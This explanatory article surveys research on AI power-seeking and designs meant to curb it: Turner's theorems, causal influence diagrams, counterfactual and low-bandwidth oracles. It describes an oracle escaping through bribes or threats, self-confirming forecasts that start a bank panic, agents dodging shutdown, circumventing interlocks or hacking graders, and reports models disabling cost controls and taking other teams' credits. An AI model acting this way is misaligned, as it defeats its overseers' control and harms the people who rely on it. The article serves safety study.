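# AI designs that limit the incentive to seek power: counterfactual oracles, imitation learners and power-limiting interlocks, and how they fail

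## Why would an AI system seek power, and what can a design do about it?

In AI safety research, power means the ability to achieve many different goals, whether through resources, intelligence or influence over people. A system seeks power when it acts to gain more of this ability. Many researchers worry that a capable AI system might do this without being asked, because power helps with almost any task its makers might set. One response is to give the system goals so good that its power does no harm, but nobody knows how to do this reliably. Another is to build the system so that it has little reason to seek power, or so that something stops it when it gains too much.

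### Policy, reward and episode

Suppose an office buys a robot that collects dirty cups. The robot's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation it can meet, such as a cup on a desk, a person in the doorway or a low battery. The robot earns one point of reward for each cup that reaches the dishwasher, and the count restarts every evening. An episode is a bounded period over which a system's reward adds up, which here is one evening's round.

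Training is a form of optimisation in which a program tries variations on the policy and keeps the changes that raise the reward. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward on average. A number between 0 and 1 called the discount rate, written γ, sets how much future reward counts. At 0 only the next step counts, while close to 1 reward in the distant future counts almost as much as reward now.

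A robot rewarded only for collecting cups can still have an incentive to avoid being switched off. If the caretaker switches it off at seven, it collects no cups after that, so a policy that includes dodging the caretaker scores higher than one that doesn't. A second battery and keys to the locked offices would also help. The battery, the keys and the dodging would all still be useful if the robot were rewarded for sorting post or sweeping floors instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its standard form in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence. He argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Sceptics suspect that people who worry about this are reading human ambition into machines.

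### A small case of Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle the question with a proof. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and always knows which state it is in. The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, possibly with some chance involved. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and they asked what optimal policies look like across all possible reward functions.

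In a simple example, an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and enter a corridor, where it chooses one of three rooms to remain in forever. Each of the four end states has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent cares only about the long run, so the reward it earns in the corridor doesn't affect its choice. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. With *n* rooms, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1).

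The random draws are a convenience, and the argument survives without them. Take any fixed scoring in which shutdown comes out on top, and swap shutdown's number with that of each room in turn:

| Scoring | Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Room C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Shut down |
| Swap with A | 6 | 10 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| Swap with B | 3 | 6 | 10 | 1 | Stay on |
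| Swap with C | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Stay on |

Four different numbers can be assigned to four states in 24 ways, of which 6 put the highest on shutdown and 18 put it elsewhere, so three scorings favour staying on for every one that favours shutdown. The original theorem is weaker than this count but much more general. For any reward function, at least half of its reshuffled versions make it optimal in the long run to avoid ending up in a given dead end, provided the agent can reach another state where it can stay. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, then showed that the fraction grows with the number of alternatives. In a toy environment with four resting places, one of them shutdown, the fraction is at least three-quarters. They add that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die at once.

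Turner and colleagues also put a number on power itself. They average, over many reward functions, the best result the agent could obtain from a state, leaving out the reward of the state it already occupies:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted total of reward that any policy can collect from state *s* under reward function *R*, and the fraction in front keeps the value bounded as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, which matches the earlier three-quarters by a coincidence of the even spread. Optimal policies don't necessarily seek power in this sense. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which the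 move towards greater power is best for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

The incentive to stay on depends heavily on the agent's horizon. If γ is 0, the agent compares only the reward for standing in the corridor with the reward for being off. Both are random draws, so staying on is better half the time and the three rooms make no difference. An agent that cares only about reward in the present episode, or only a few steps ahead, is called myopic, and myopia is one of the main properties a designer might aim for.

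### What the theorem does not show about trained systems

Turner and colleagues say that their results apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes in full, and that they do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality. They instead require training to be retargetable, meaning that rearranging the reward values can change which kind of outcome the trained agent brings about. They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of locked rooms and treasure. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never reaches the first key, so it stays in the first room regardless of the rewards for items further on. An algorithm that explores well can learn to fetch whichever item has the highest reward, and most of those items are outside the first room. If this account is right, the harmlessness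 of weak agents is poor evidence that strong ones will be harmless, though Turner and Tadepalli say that going from Atari to the real world is speculation.

There is a bigger gap between the reward and what the trained system ends up pursuing, as Turner argued in a later essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In training, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but this does not make reward the system's goal. The cup robot may learn habits involving cups and have no interest in points. If so, counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals of trained systems. Krakovna and Kramar tried to bridge this gap in 2023. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they argued formally that an agent which learns some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument applies to learned goals, but it relies on assumptions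 about which goals training leaves possible.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) challenges the theorem's reliance on counting states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states (counting sheep, for example) that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that the agent will tend to go there. Either designers can defuse the threat by adding a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to behaviour. Thorstad adds that an agent maximises the values it has, and that its behaviour under reshuffled values is little evidence of what it will do.

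This seems right about the three-quarters figure, which describes a set of reward functions and is not the probability that a given product will resist its off switch. But the cup robot's reason to dodge the caretaker comes from what the robot is rewarded for, and doesn't depend on counting reward functions.

Thorstad also separates two claims that Bostrom's formulation conflates: that power would be useful for a goal, and that an agent with that goal will pursue power. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own aims, but Thorstad does not rob banks, because other things matter too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues similarly that the usefulness of self-preservation implies nothing about what agents will do until we specify which goals they have and how much weight they give each one. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the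 thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. On Tarsney's analysis, the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is also the case people worry about most.

In experiments, current systems show this behaviour at a low rate. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that most versions of the task prohibited. One shortcut was to disable the cost controls that were about to end a training run, and another was to take a different team's cloud credits without approval. The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. Blocking the official route, so that only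 the shortcut would finish the job, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. In earlier tests, models sabotaged shutdown far more often, but follow-up work traced much of this to ambiguous instructions.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

A designer can ask whether a particular system has an incentive to influence a particular thing, meaning that doing so would raise the score the system is built or trained to maximise. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes how to look for such incentives with a causal influence diagram. The diagram has nodes for the system's decisions, its utility (the reward, in the cases here) and everything else. Arrows show cause and effect, except that arrows into a decision show what the system knows when it decides.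 In the paper's example, a program recommends a daily calorie intake, knows the user's step count, and is scored on the user's fitness. Physical activity affects both step count and fitness. No arrow runs from the recommendation to physical activity, so in this diagram the program cannot influence how much the user moves.

For an incentive to influence a variable X, then, two stretches of path have to be there:

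$$\text{action} \;\rightarrow\; \cdots \;\rightarrow\; X \;\rightarrow\; \cdots \;\rightarrow\; \text{reward}$$

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains why both paths are necessary. Without a path from the action to X, the system cannot affect X, and without a path from X to the reward, it gains nothing by doing so. In the cup robot's diagram, the off switch has both paths, since the robot can block the caretaker's way to it and gets no reward once it is off. The caretaker's mood has only the first path. But if an annoyed caretaker is more likely to reach for the switch, the diagram needs an arrow from the mood to the switch, and the robot has an incentive to keep the caretaker happy. The method can therefore miss an incentive if the diagram leaves out an arrow.

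A complete path in a diagram makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee one. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that at least one way of filling in the diagram's numbers produces the incentive, but other ways may not. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives from intentions. An incentive concerns whether an optimal policy would benefit from controlling a variable, while an intention concerns why a particular agent chose its policy.

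### Where a design can intervene

Each design addresses a different part of the problem. The most direct approach is to stop the system from earning reward by influencing the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that predicts share prices and earns reward for accuracy. If traders trust it, a forecast that a company will be worthless can ruin the company and so come true. The diagram of this system therefore has a path from answer to market to reward. A counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, has no such path. An imitation learner does what a person would do in the same situation instead of maximising reward. A myopic system optimises over too short a period for gaining power to be useful. Other designs keep the goal but subtract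 a penalty from the reward when the agent's power grows. An interlock stops the agent once a measure of its power passes a set limit.

The first four designs target the incentive to seek power, while a plain interlock removes the ability. A system can have one without the other. A counterfactual oracle can still move a market if people read its forecast, but it gets no reward for choosing the forecast for that effect. An agent behind an interlock may still have a strong incentive to seek more power, which also gives it a reason to get around the interlock, so the interlock must hold against an agent that gains by breaking it. Removing the incentive is more attractive where it works, because the system then has no reason to get around a barrier, but it leaves no barrier if the analysis was wrong.

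The analysis can also be wrong when the diagram is right. The diagram shows the reward used in training. After training, the policy is usually frozen and no more reward arrives, but Everitt, Kumar and colleagues assume that the system goes on acting as if it were maximising the old reward. That assumption fails in cases of inner misalignment, where training produces a system that pursues a goal other than the one it was scored on. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also picked up collecting keys as a separate goal. In surroundings full of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems train on broader data. He also points out that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake, which is some comfort, although a system that can explain a mistake may still make it.

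The difficulty is serious for designs that work by removing an incentive. Suppose the cup robot's reward stops at the end of each evening, so nothing it does tonight can earn it points tomorrow. If training has still left it with the goal of a full dishwasher every night from now on, it has a reason to be running tomorrow, and that reason won't appear in the diagram of its training reward.

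## How does a counterfactual oracle work?

An oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. It can't send money, hire people or copy itself to another computer, so it looks much easier to control than a system that acts for itself. But it can still affect the world, because people ask it questions in order to act on the answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025), which proposes building a predictor with no goals of its own, acknowledges that even a question-answering system can count as an agent that acts on its surroundings indirectly.

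In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs meant to keep an oracle useful without giving it a reason to exploit that path. The better known is the counterfactual oracle.

### The answer that leads to release

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case rather than trying to estimate how persuasive an AI system could become. In their model, the oracle receives a question and picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode with an ordinary reward. At least one, labelled *e*, leads people to release the oracle, which then collects the highest possible reward. The output *e* might be a bribe, a threat, or advice that looks harmless but leads to the release much later. An oracle that maximises its reward will choose *e*.

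The assumption is deliberately extreme, on the reasoning that a design that holds against an arbitrarily clever oracle also holds against a weaker one. The paper does mention informal role-playing games in which one person played the oracle and another guarded it, and the oracle players persuaded the guard to let them out surprisingly often.

One remedy is to switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer, so that *e* brings no reward. But then a correct answer brings no reward either, so the oracle has no incentive to be right. The design therefore needs a way to reward accuracy without also rewarding influence.

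### Scoring a forecast that nobody can affect

Suppose the question concerns a number *F*, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle answers *o*. A scoring rule S(*F*, *o*) turns the answer and the eventual outcome into a score. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting its true expectation, $o=\mathbb{E}(F)$. The simplest example is the squared error with a minus sign, $-(F-o)^2$. Armstrong and O'Rourke also give a general recipe, which works for any smooth function *g* that curves strictly upwards:

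$$S_g(F,o)=g(o)+(F-o)\,g'(o)$$

To see why this is proper, let *m* be the forecaster's expectation of *F*. The expected score is then $g(o)+(m-o)g'(o)$, which is the height at *m* of the tangent to *g* at *o*. Because *g* curves upward, the tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at *o*, so the expected score reaches its maximum, $g(m)$, only when *o* = *m*. Choosing $g(o)=o^2$ gives $F^2-(F-o)^2$, which is the squared-error rule plus a term the forecaster can't change.

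The same idea works for probabilities. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses S(*p*, *q*) for the expected score of a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p*. A scoring rule is proper if S(*q*, *q*) is at least as high as S(*p*, *q*) for every *p*, and strictly proper if any dishonest report has a lower expected score. Under one strictly proper rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The negative of this score is the standard loss for training language models.

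All of this assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Few papers state this assumption, but *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that lists it as an explicit condition. If readers react to the forecast, the forecaster can influence even the harmless-looking $F^2$ above.

### Predictions that make themselves true

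A self-confirming prediction comes true because people read it and act on it. Economists argued about public predictions long before anyone applied the problem to AI. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, since the public can react in ways that make them false. Grunberg and Modigliani answered him in 1954, as did Simon. According to Heitzig's *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), they used a fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public prediction exists. For a single probability, the argument can be shown by plotting the probability that results from each announcement against the probability announced. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal and the announcement is therefore correct.

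Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a learner can find such predictions efficiently. He adds that they can be poor predictions, matching the outcomes perfectly while explaining none of the variation between cases. The effect also appears in a laboratory experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026). In it, 201 people made the same kind of choice five times, and after each round they saw the AI's prediction, their own choice and the result. People's behaviour shifted with the way the AI predicted. The AI never updated its predictions, so where they became more accurate, it was because people had changed their behaviour.

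*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) traces concern about this effect in oracles to Armstrong and O'Rourke. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate it with a newspaper's AI that forecasts the chance of a bank run. The higher the forecast, the more readers withdraw their money. In their formula, announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run makes that the actual chance.

An honest forecaster would have to choose between these, but one that maximises its score would give a different answer. Under the squared-error rule, announcing either 10% or 90% carries an expected penalty of 0.09. Applying the same rule to their formula shows that the forecaster minimises its penalty by announcing that a run is certain. This raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and reduces the expected penalty to 0.054. The oracle therefore gets its best score by starting a panic, even if it isn't hostile to the bank and doesn't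 want to escape. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one honest answer in which a dishonest answer scores higher.

### Grading only the hidden answers

The counterfactual oracle restores the missing assumption by grading the oracle only when its answer can't have affected anything. One episode runs as follows.

1. Someone asks about a measurable quantity *F* and fixes in advance where an automatic system will later look up its value.
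2. The oracle produces its answer *o*, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random draw decides whether an erasure event, *E*, takes place. The chance of erasure is small.
4. If *E* happens, the answer stays hidden from people for good. The automatic system waits until the value of *F* is known, compares it with *o* and pays the oracle S(*F*, *o*). The episode ends.
5. If *E* doesn't happen, the oracle receives zero and shuts down at once. Only then do people read *o*.

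Let $I_E$ equal 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The oracle's reward is

$$R=I_E\cdot S(F,o)$$

and its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}(R)=P(E)\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[S(F,o)\mid E\big]+\big(1-P(E)\big)\cdot 0$$

The term for answers that people read is zero whatever the oracle says. The factor P(*E*) shrinks the expected reward of every answer equally, so it doesn't change which answer is best. If erasures happen once in a hundred questions, the oracle has the same best answer as it would if they happened every other time. What remains is the expected score given erasure. Since nobody reads *o* in those episodes, *F* can't depend on it:

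$$\mathbb{E}(F\mid E,o)=\mathbb{E}(F\mid E)$$

A proper scoring rule now works as intended, and the best answer is $o=\mathbb{E}(F\mid E)$, the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads the prediction. With the squared-error rule the algebra takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-(F-o)^2\mid E\big]=-\mathrm{Var}(F\mid E)-\big(o-\mathbb{E}(F\mid E)\big)^2$$

The oracle can do nothing about the variance, and the other term is smallest when the answer equals the conditional expectation.

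The escape answer *e* no longer benefits the oracle. If people read it, the oracle has already received a reward of zero and shut down. If nobody reads it, nobody releases the oracle, and *e* is just a bad forecast. This argument assumes that the oracle gives no weight to what happens after the episode and can't tamper with the automatic grading. The draw must also be unpredictable. If the oracle could recognise the episodes in which people would read its answer, it would have no incentive to answer well in them, because every answer there earns zero.

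### What people can ask

Because the oracle learns only from erased episodes, the quality of the answers people read depends on how well those episodes are graded. This limits which questions the oracle can usefully answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure, so that the automatic system has a result to grade against. If the hospital ran the trial only when the oracle recommended it, an erased answer would never receive a proper grade.

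After an erasure, people also must not put the same question to a second oracle. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the events that the first and second oracles' answers are erased. If the first oracle can predict that people will turn to the second, its best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F\mid E_1)$, which describes a world where people have read the second oracle's forecast. They wanted $\mathbb{E}(F\mid E_1,E_2)$, the expected value when neither forecast influences the outcome.

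Within these limits the oracle can say as much as its users like. They can ask *m* questions in one episode and add up the scores, with one erasure covering all of them:

$$R=I_E\big(S(F_1,o_1)+S(F_2,o_2)+\cdots+S(F_m,o_m)\big)$$

They can also ask for the most likely outcome of an uncertain event and its probability. The oracle names an outcome *x* and a probability *o*, and the scoring rule compares *o* with 1 if *x* happens and with 0 if it doesn't. Whichever outcome the oracle names, it does best by giving that outcome's true probability, and its expected score is then *g*(*o*). If *g* rises with *o*, the oracle gets the highest expected score by naming the most likely outcome.

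### Twenty-six companies

To show what such answers mean, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its input was a row of 26 numbers, with a 1 in the position of the company in question and 0 everywhere else, and its output was a single predicted profit. In an erased episode company number *i* earned 26 − *i*, so the first company earned 25 and the last earned nothing. When the public saw the prediction, investors and customers reacted to it. A company that would have earned *c* then earned 70% of *c* plus 60% of the predicted figure:

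$$F=0.7c+0.6o$$

The network received feedback only from erased episodes, and its mean squared error on those episodes fell to zero. On the episodes where the public saw the prediction, the error stayed well above zero no matter how long the network trained.

For example, the twentieth company earns 6 if nobody reads the forecast, so a fully trained oracle forecasts 6. When the public reads this forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The forecast is 1.8 too low, and more training won't help, because the oracle was graded only on what happens when nobody reads the forecast, and 6 is correct in that case. In general, the oracle forecasts *c* and the company earns 1.3*c*. If each company comes up equally often, the formula gives an average squared error of about 19.

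A self-confirming answer has to satisfy *o* = 0.7*c* + 0.6*o*, which gives *o* = 1.75*c*, or 10.5 for this company. Suppose a more ordinary learner started at 6 and then always forecast the most recent profit. Its next forecasts would be 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, and they would keep rising towards 10.5. They would end up accurate, but they would also have pushed the profit 75% above what the company would have earned without them.

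The experiment illustrates well what a counterfactual answer is, but it hardly tests safety, because a network that fits 26 numbers can't manipulate anybody and the set-up contains no escape answer. It also shows that a user who takes the 6 as a forecast of the actual profit will be misled. One of the main doubts about the design is whether people can make good use of counterfactual answers.

### The same design as a diagram

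The diagram of any ordinary oracle, like that of the share-price program, has one arrow from the answer to the world and another from the world to the reward. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues describe the counterfactual oracle as a design that never has both arrows at once. After the user submits the question, a biased coin selects one of two modes.

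| Mode | Do people read the answer? | Reward | Missing arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mode | Yes | Always 0 | From the world to the reward |
| Reward mode | No | 1 if correct, −1 if not | From the answer to the world |

The oracle can't increase its reward by using its answer to change the world. In reward mode, it would get more reward if the world came to match its answer, but the answer has no way to affect the world. In read mode, the answer can influence events, but the reward doesn't depend on them.

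In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues use a twin network, a single diagram that contains two copies of the world. In one copy, people read the oracle's answer and react to it. In the other, nobody reads it, and the reward depends only on this copy. The answer can therefore change the actual world without affecting the reward. Since we can't run history twice to see what would have happened, the coin provides a substitute. In episodes where the answer is erased, the unread world is the actual one, and the oracle can't tell beforehand which episodes those will be.

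### The design as a way of training a model

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the oracle as a system that maximises reward. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) describes it in more familiar terms, as a form of supervised learning. In supervised learning, a model receives an input and produces an output, and training adjusts the model to bring that output closer to a correct answer, called the label. In Dai's account, "erasure" means that the current episode has been selected for training.

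For example, a service might have a model forecast a thousand share prices each morning. The service then withholds ten of the forecasts at random and publishes the other 990. A week later, it compares the ten withheld forecasts with the actual prices and updates the model using only those results. The model learns slowly because it gets feedback on only ten forecasts in a thousand, but because those ten were withheld, they couldn't affect the prices they were compared with.

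The model's output must not influence the labels. In most supervised learning this is true without anyone arranging it, since a photograph of a cat shows a cat whatever the classifier says. With share prices, someone has to arrange it by locking the forecast away until the label exists. Dai notes that people may look at the question to produce the label, as long as they don't see the model's answer. The model also keeps learning for as long as the service runs, so it can adjust when the market changes, although it may perform badly while it catches up. Dai first wrote that this arrangement rules out any cheating on the grade, but changed his mind after Alex Turner objected that a physical machine still produces the grade.

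The random draw was already part of an earlier proposal by Paul Christiano, counterfactual oversight. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* addresses the problem that developers usually collect training data before they deploy a model, so the cases it meets in deployment may differ from those it learned on. Christiano proposes letting the system decide about a case first, and only then choosing at random whether to label that case and use it as training data. If the system can't predict the choice, it can't tell the training cases from the rest, so a system that behaves well on the training cases must also behave well on the others.

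Christiano thought this method was overkill for most purposes, and would be surprised if anyone ever needed a cryptographic random number generator to pick training cases. He liked that it takes fairly few resources and should still work in extreme cases. He mainly wanted to use it for training on a person's judgement of what the system ought to do, rather than for forecasting. The system then learns to predict what the person would have told it if asked. Dai points out that this is a counterfactual oracle applied to imitating people.

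Christiano also asked Armstrong whether the oracle needed a reward function at all. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) answers that it doesn't. A sequence predictor, which predicts the next observation from past ones, is enough if its history includes a special marker wherever an erasure took place. To get a counterfactual answer, the operators have it predict the next observation as though the marker had just appeared. They can also have it predict without the marker and compare the two results. A large gap is a sign that the forecast would change the outcome a good deal if people read it. For the twentieth company, the two predictions would be 6 and 10.5.

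### A blank screen inside the model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, moved the erasures out of the real world. Each of his systems operates and gathers observations in a learning world. It uses those observations to build a separate model, the planning world, in which it works out its best action. Holtman deliberately makes the planning world inaccurate in a way that removes an unwanted incentive, although designers usually want it to be as accurate as possible.

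Holtman's oracle displays text on a computer screen. In its planning world, the people looking at it always see a blank screen. The oracle searches for the answer that would best describe what happens in that world, then displays it on the real screen, where people do read it. A threat or a self-confirming forecast gains nothing in the search, because nobody in the planning world sees it. Holtman notes that people who ask about future risks would rather have predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. The counterfactual answer suits this purpose well, since it describes the accident that will happen if nobody hears the warning.

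This version defines the oracle's goal without withholding any answers, so in principle people could read all of them. But the system still has to learn to predict how people behave when the screen is blank, and if the screen is never blank, it has no examples to learn from. Holtman observes that the random erasures in the original design solve this problem, and that they can be seen as a kind of exploration, in which a system occasionally does something unusual to find out what follows. He also suggests a source of data that doesn't require erasing answers. Someone who asked about the weather last Tuesday learned nothing about next month's wheat price from the answer, so a sophisticated learner could treat that screen as blank when learning to answer the wheat question.

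### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design lets people read every answer but limits what the oracle can say. The designers list the permitted answers, none of which could plausibly lead to the oracle's release. In the most extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, they might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. The oracle would still get more reward by escaping, but no permitted answer would let it escape.

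The reward can depend on anything that happens between the question and the end of the episode. Suppose the list names the companies on a stock exchange and the question is which share will do best over the next week. If the company that the oracle picks finishes in place *r* among *n* companies, the reward could be

$$R=\frac{n-r}{n-1}$$

With 26 companies, the oracle earns 1 for choosing the winner, 0.96 for the runner-up and 0 for the last. The reward can also be based on people's judgement, which lets them ask a wider range of questions. To decide which research project to fund, people could fund both the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. A counterfactual oracle would struggle with that question, because nobody would fund a project based on advice they hadn't read.

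Since people always read the answer, the list doesn't prevent self-confirming predictions. An oracle that names a share can send its price up. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose outcome doesn't depend on the answer, or whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. If a company would have come first anyway, the announcement does no harm by widening its lead. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the oracle is then choosing the result.

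The oracle must also be myopic, with each answer counting as a separate episode. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Using several oracles brings back the same risk. Suppose the designers are confident that any five-bit message is safe, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could get five bits from each of two oracles. If they can't grade the first half until they have the second, both rewards depend on what people do after reading the whole message. Each oracle then gains by supplying half of a ten-bit message that gets them both released, and nobody has checked the ten-bit messages for safety. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the combination only if the operators can verify the first five bits without the second five, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they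 start the second.

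## Where do counterfactual oracles fail?

The argument for the counterfactual oracle assumes a single oracle, a question that a machine can grade, and a grader that the oracle can't influence. Each assumption could fail in real use. The first company to build such an oracle would face a shortage of training data, while oracles could collude only if they were clever enough to predict each other.

### Few questions and few lessons

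The need for automatic grading rules out many questions people would like to ask, such as whether a proposed law is fair, because no data feed will ever supply the answer. The oracle can instead predict what a panel of experts will conclude, but it is then at best as good as the panel. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* also lists a risk in predicting people. An oracle that can't predict them exactly has to approximate them, and the approximation may behave like a person with values that no human holds.

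Even questions with a clear grade teach the oracle slowly. If ε is the probability of an erasure, then

$$\text{questions needed}=\frac{\text{training cases}}{\varepsilon}$$

If 1% of answers are erased, it takes 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 training cases. A firm that asks ten questions a day would need 27 years to ask that many, and a question about next year's profit takes another year to grade. Raising the erasure rate to 50% reduces the number of questions to 2,000, but nobody sees half the answers.

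Designers can get by with far fewer erasures if they train the oracle on historical records first and then use erasures to keep it up to date. Rubi and Johannes explain in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that the records can't replace erasures entirely, because they contain no case in which the oracle's own forecast could have changed the outcome. A model that fits the records perfectly might therefore go on to predict either what happens when people read its forecast or what happens when nobody does. Erasures push it towards the second, because they supply labels from situations where people would normally have read the forecast but nobody did.

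The zero reward in read episodes causes a smaller problem if training treats it as feedback. The oracle then gets no reward for 99 good answers in every 100 and may learn the wrong thing from them. Dai's supervised version avoids this by leaving those episodes out of training. An untrained oracle that tries answers at random could also produce a dangerous message, and people would probably read it. But random output is extremely unlikely to be persuasive, and the reward gives the oracle no incentive to write persuasive text.

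### When the answer leaks back

Someone who loses an answer to an erasure is likely to ask again, and the second answer can affect how the first is graded. Suppose an investor asks about the company in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, which earns 6 if nobody reads a forecast. Monday's answer is erased, so the investor asks again on Tuesday in different words. This time people almost certainly read the answer, and the profit responds to it. The automatic system later grades Monday's hidden answer against a profit that Tuesday's answer has already changed.

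Rubi and Johannes think operators are likely to do this, because they will want answers to all their questions. Published answers can also reveal information about hidden ones without anyone repeating a question, because the oracle's answers to different questions are logically connected. For example, a published forecast of a supplier's sales may reveal a good deal about the hidden forecast of its customer's profit.

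One suggested remedy has the oracle assume that all its later answers will stay hidden too. At a 1% erasure rate, three answers in a row would be hidden only once in a million times, so the oracle would have almost no examples to learn from. Its forecasts would also describe an unusual situation, in which a user has repeatedly asked the same question, received no answer, and may be acting out of frustration. Discouraging repeated questions seems more practical.

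The problem can also arise when two oracles are each asked only once. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if its own forecast stayed hidden but people read the other oracle's forecast.

The profit example shows where this leads. A company that would have earned *c* earns 0.7*c* + 0.6*o* once the public reads a forecast of *o*. Suppose each oracle takes it for granted that the public will read the other's forecast. Their best answers are then

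$$o_1=0.7c+0.6\,o_2,\qquad o_2=0.7c+0.6\,o_1$$

If each oracle keeps adjusting to the other, their answers for the company that earns 6 climb to 10.5, the self-confirming forecast the design was meant to avoid. A 1% chance that the other forecast also stays hidden lowers the figure only to 10.39.

Neither oracle has tried to influence anything, and each has given the best answer to the question it was trained on. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling, so two oracles could agree on any of them, including the forecast of a panic.

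All the oracles could share a single random draw, so that their answers are all hidden at the same time. If two oracles instead have independent 1% chances of hiding their answers, both answers stay hidden once in 10,000 questions, and collecting 1,000 such cases would take ten million questions. A shared draw removes that delay, but competing companies would have to agree to it. It also wouldn't cover other forecasters, and Rubi and Johannes see no clear distinction between an oracle and the software and people whose predictions already move markets.

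Another design has the oracle predict a world in which it doesn't exist. People in that world would still want an answer, so they might build a second oracle, and the first oracle's forecast would have to include the effect of the second one's answer. To stop this regress, the designers could specify a world in which nobody can build an oracle. A forecast of that world might still be useful for a technical research problem, but it would be a poor guide to AI policy, and nobody knows how to collect training data from such a world.

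A more modest version replaces the oracle with a simple program that publishes fixed probabilities. The real oracle then predicts what would happen after people read them. This keeps the imagined world close to ours and avoids the search for a self-confirming answer, provided that the oracle cannot influence what the program publishes.

### A grader made of hardware

Alex Turner objected to Dai that a physical machine produces the grade. This objection applies even if the machine only measures the distance between the answer and the label. Turner argued that making the machine very hard to hack has the same problem as locking up a dangerous AI, because the designers are still running a system that looks for ways to hurt them.

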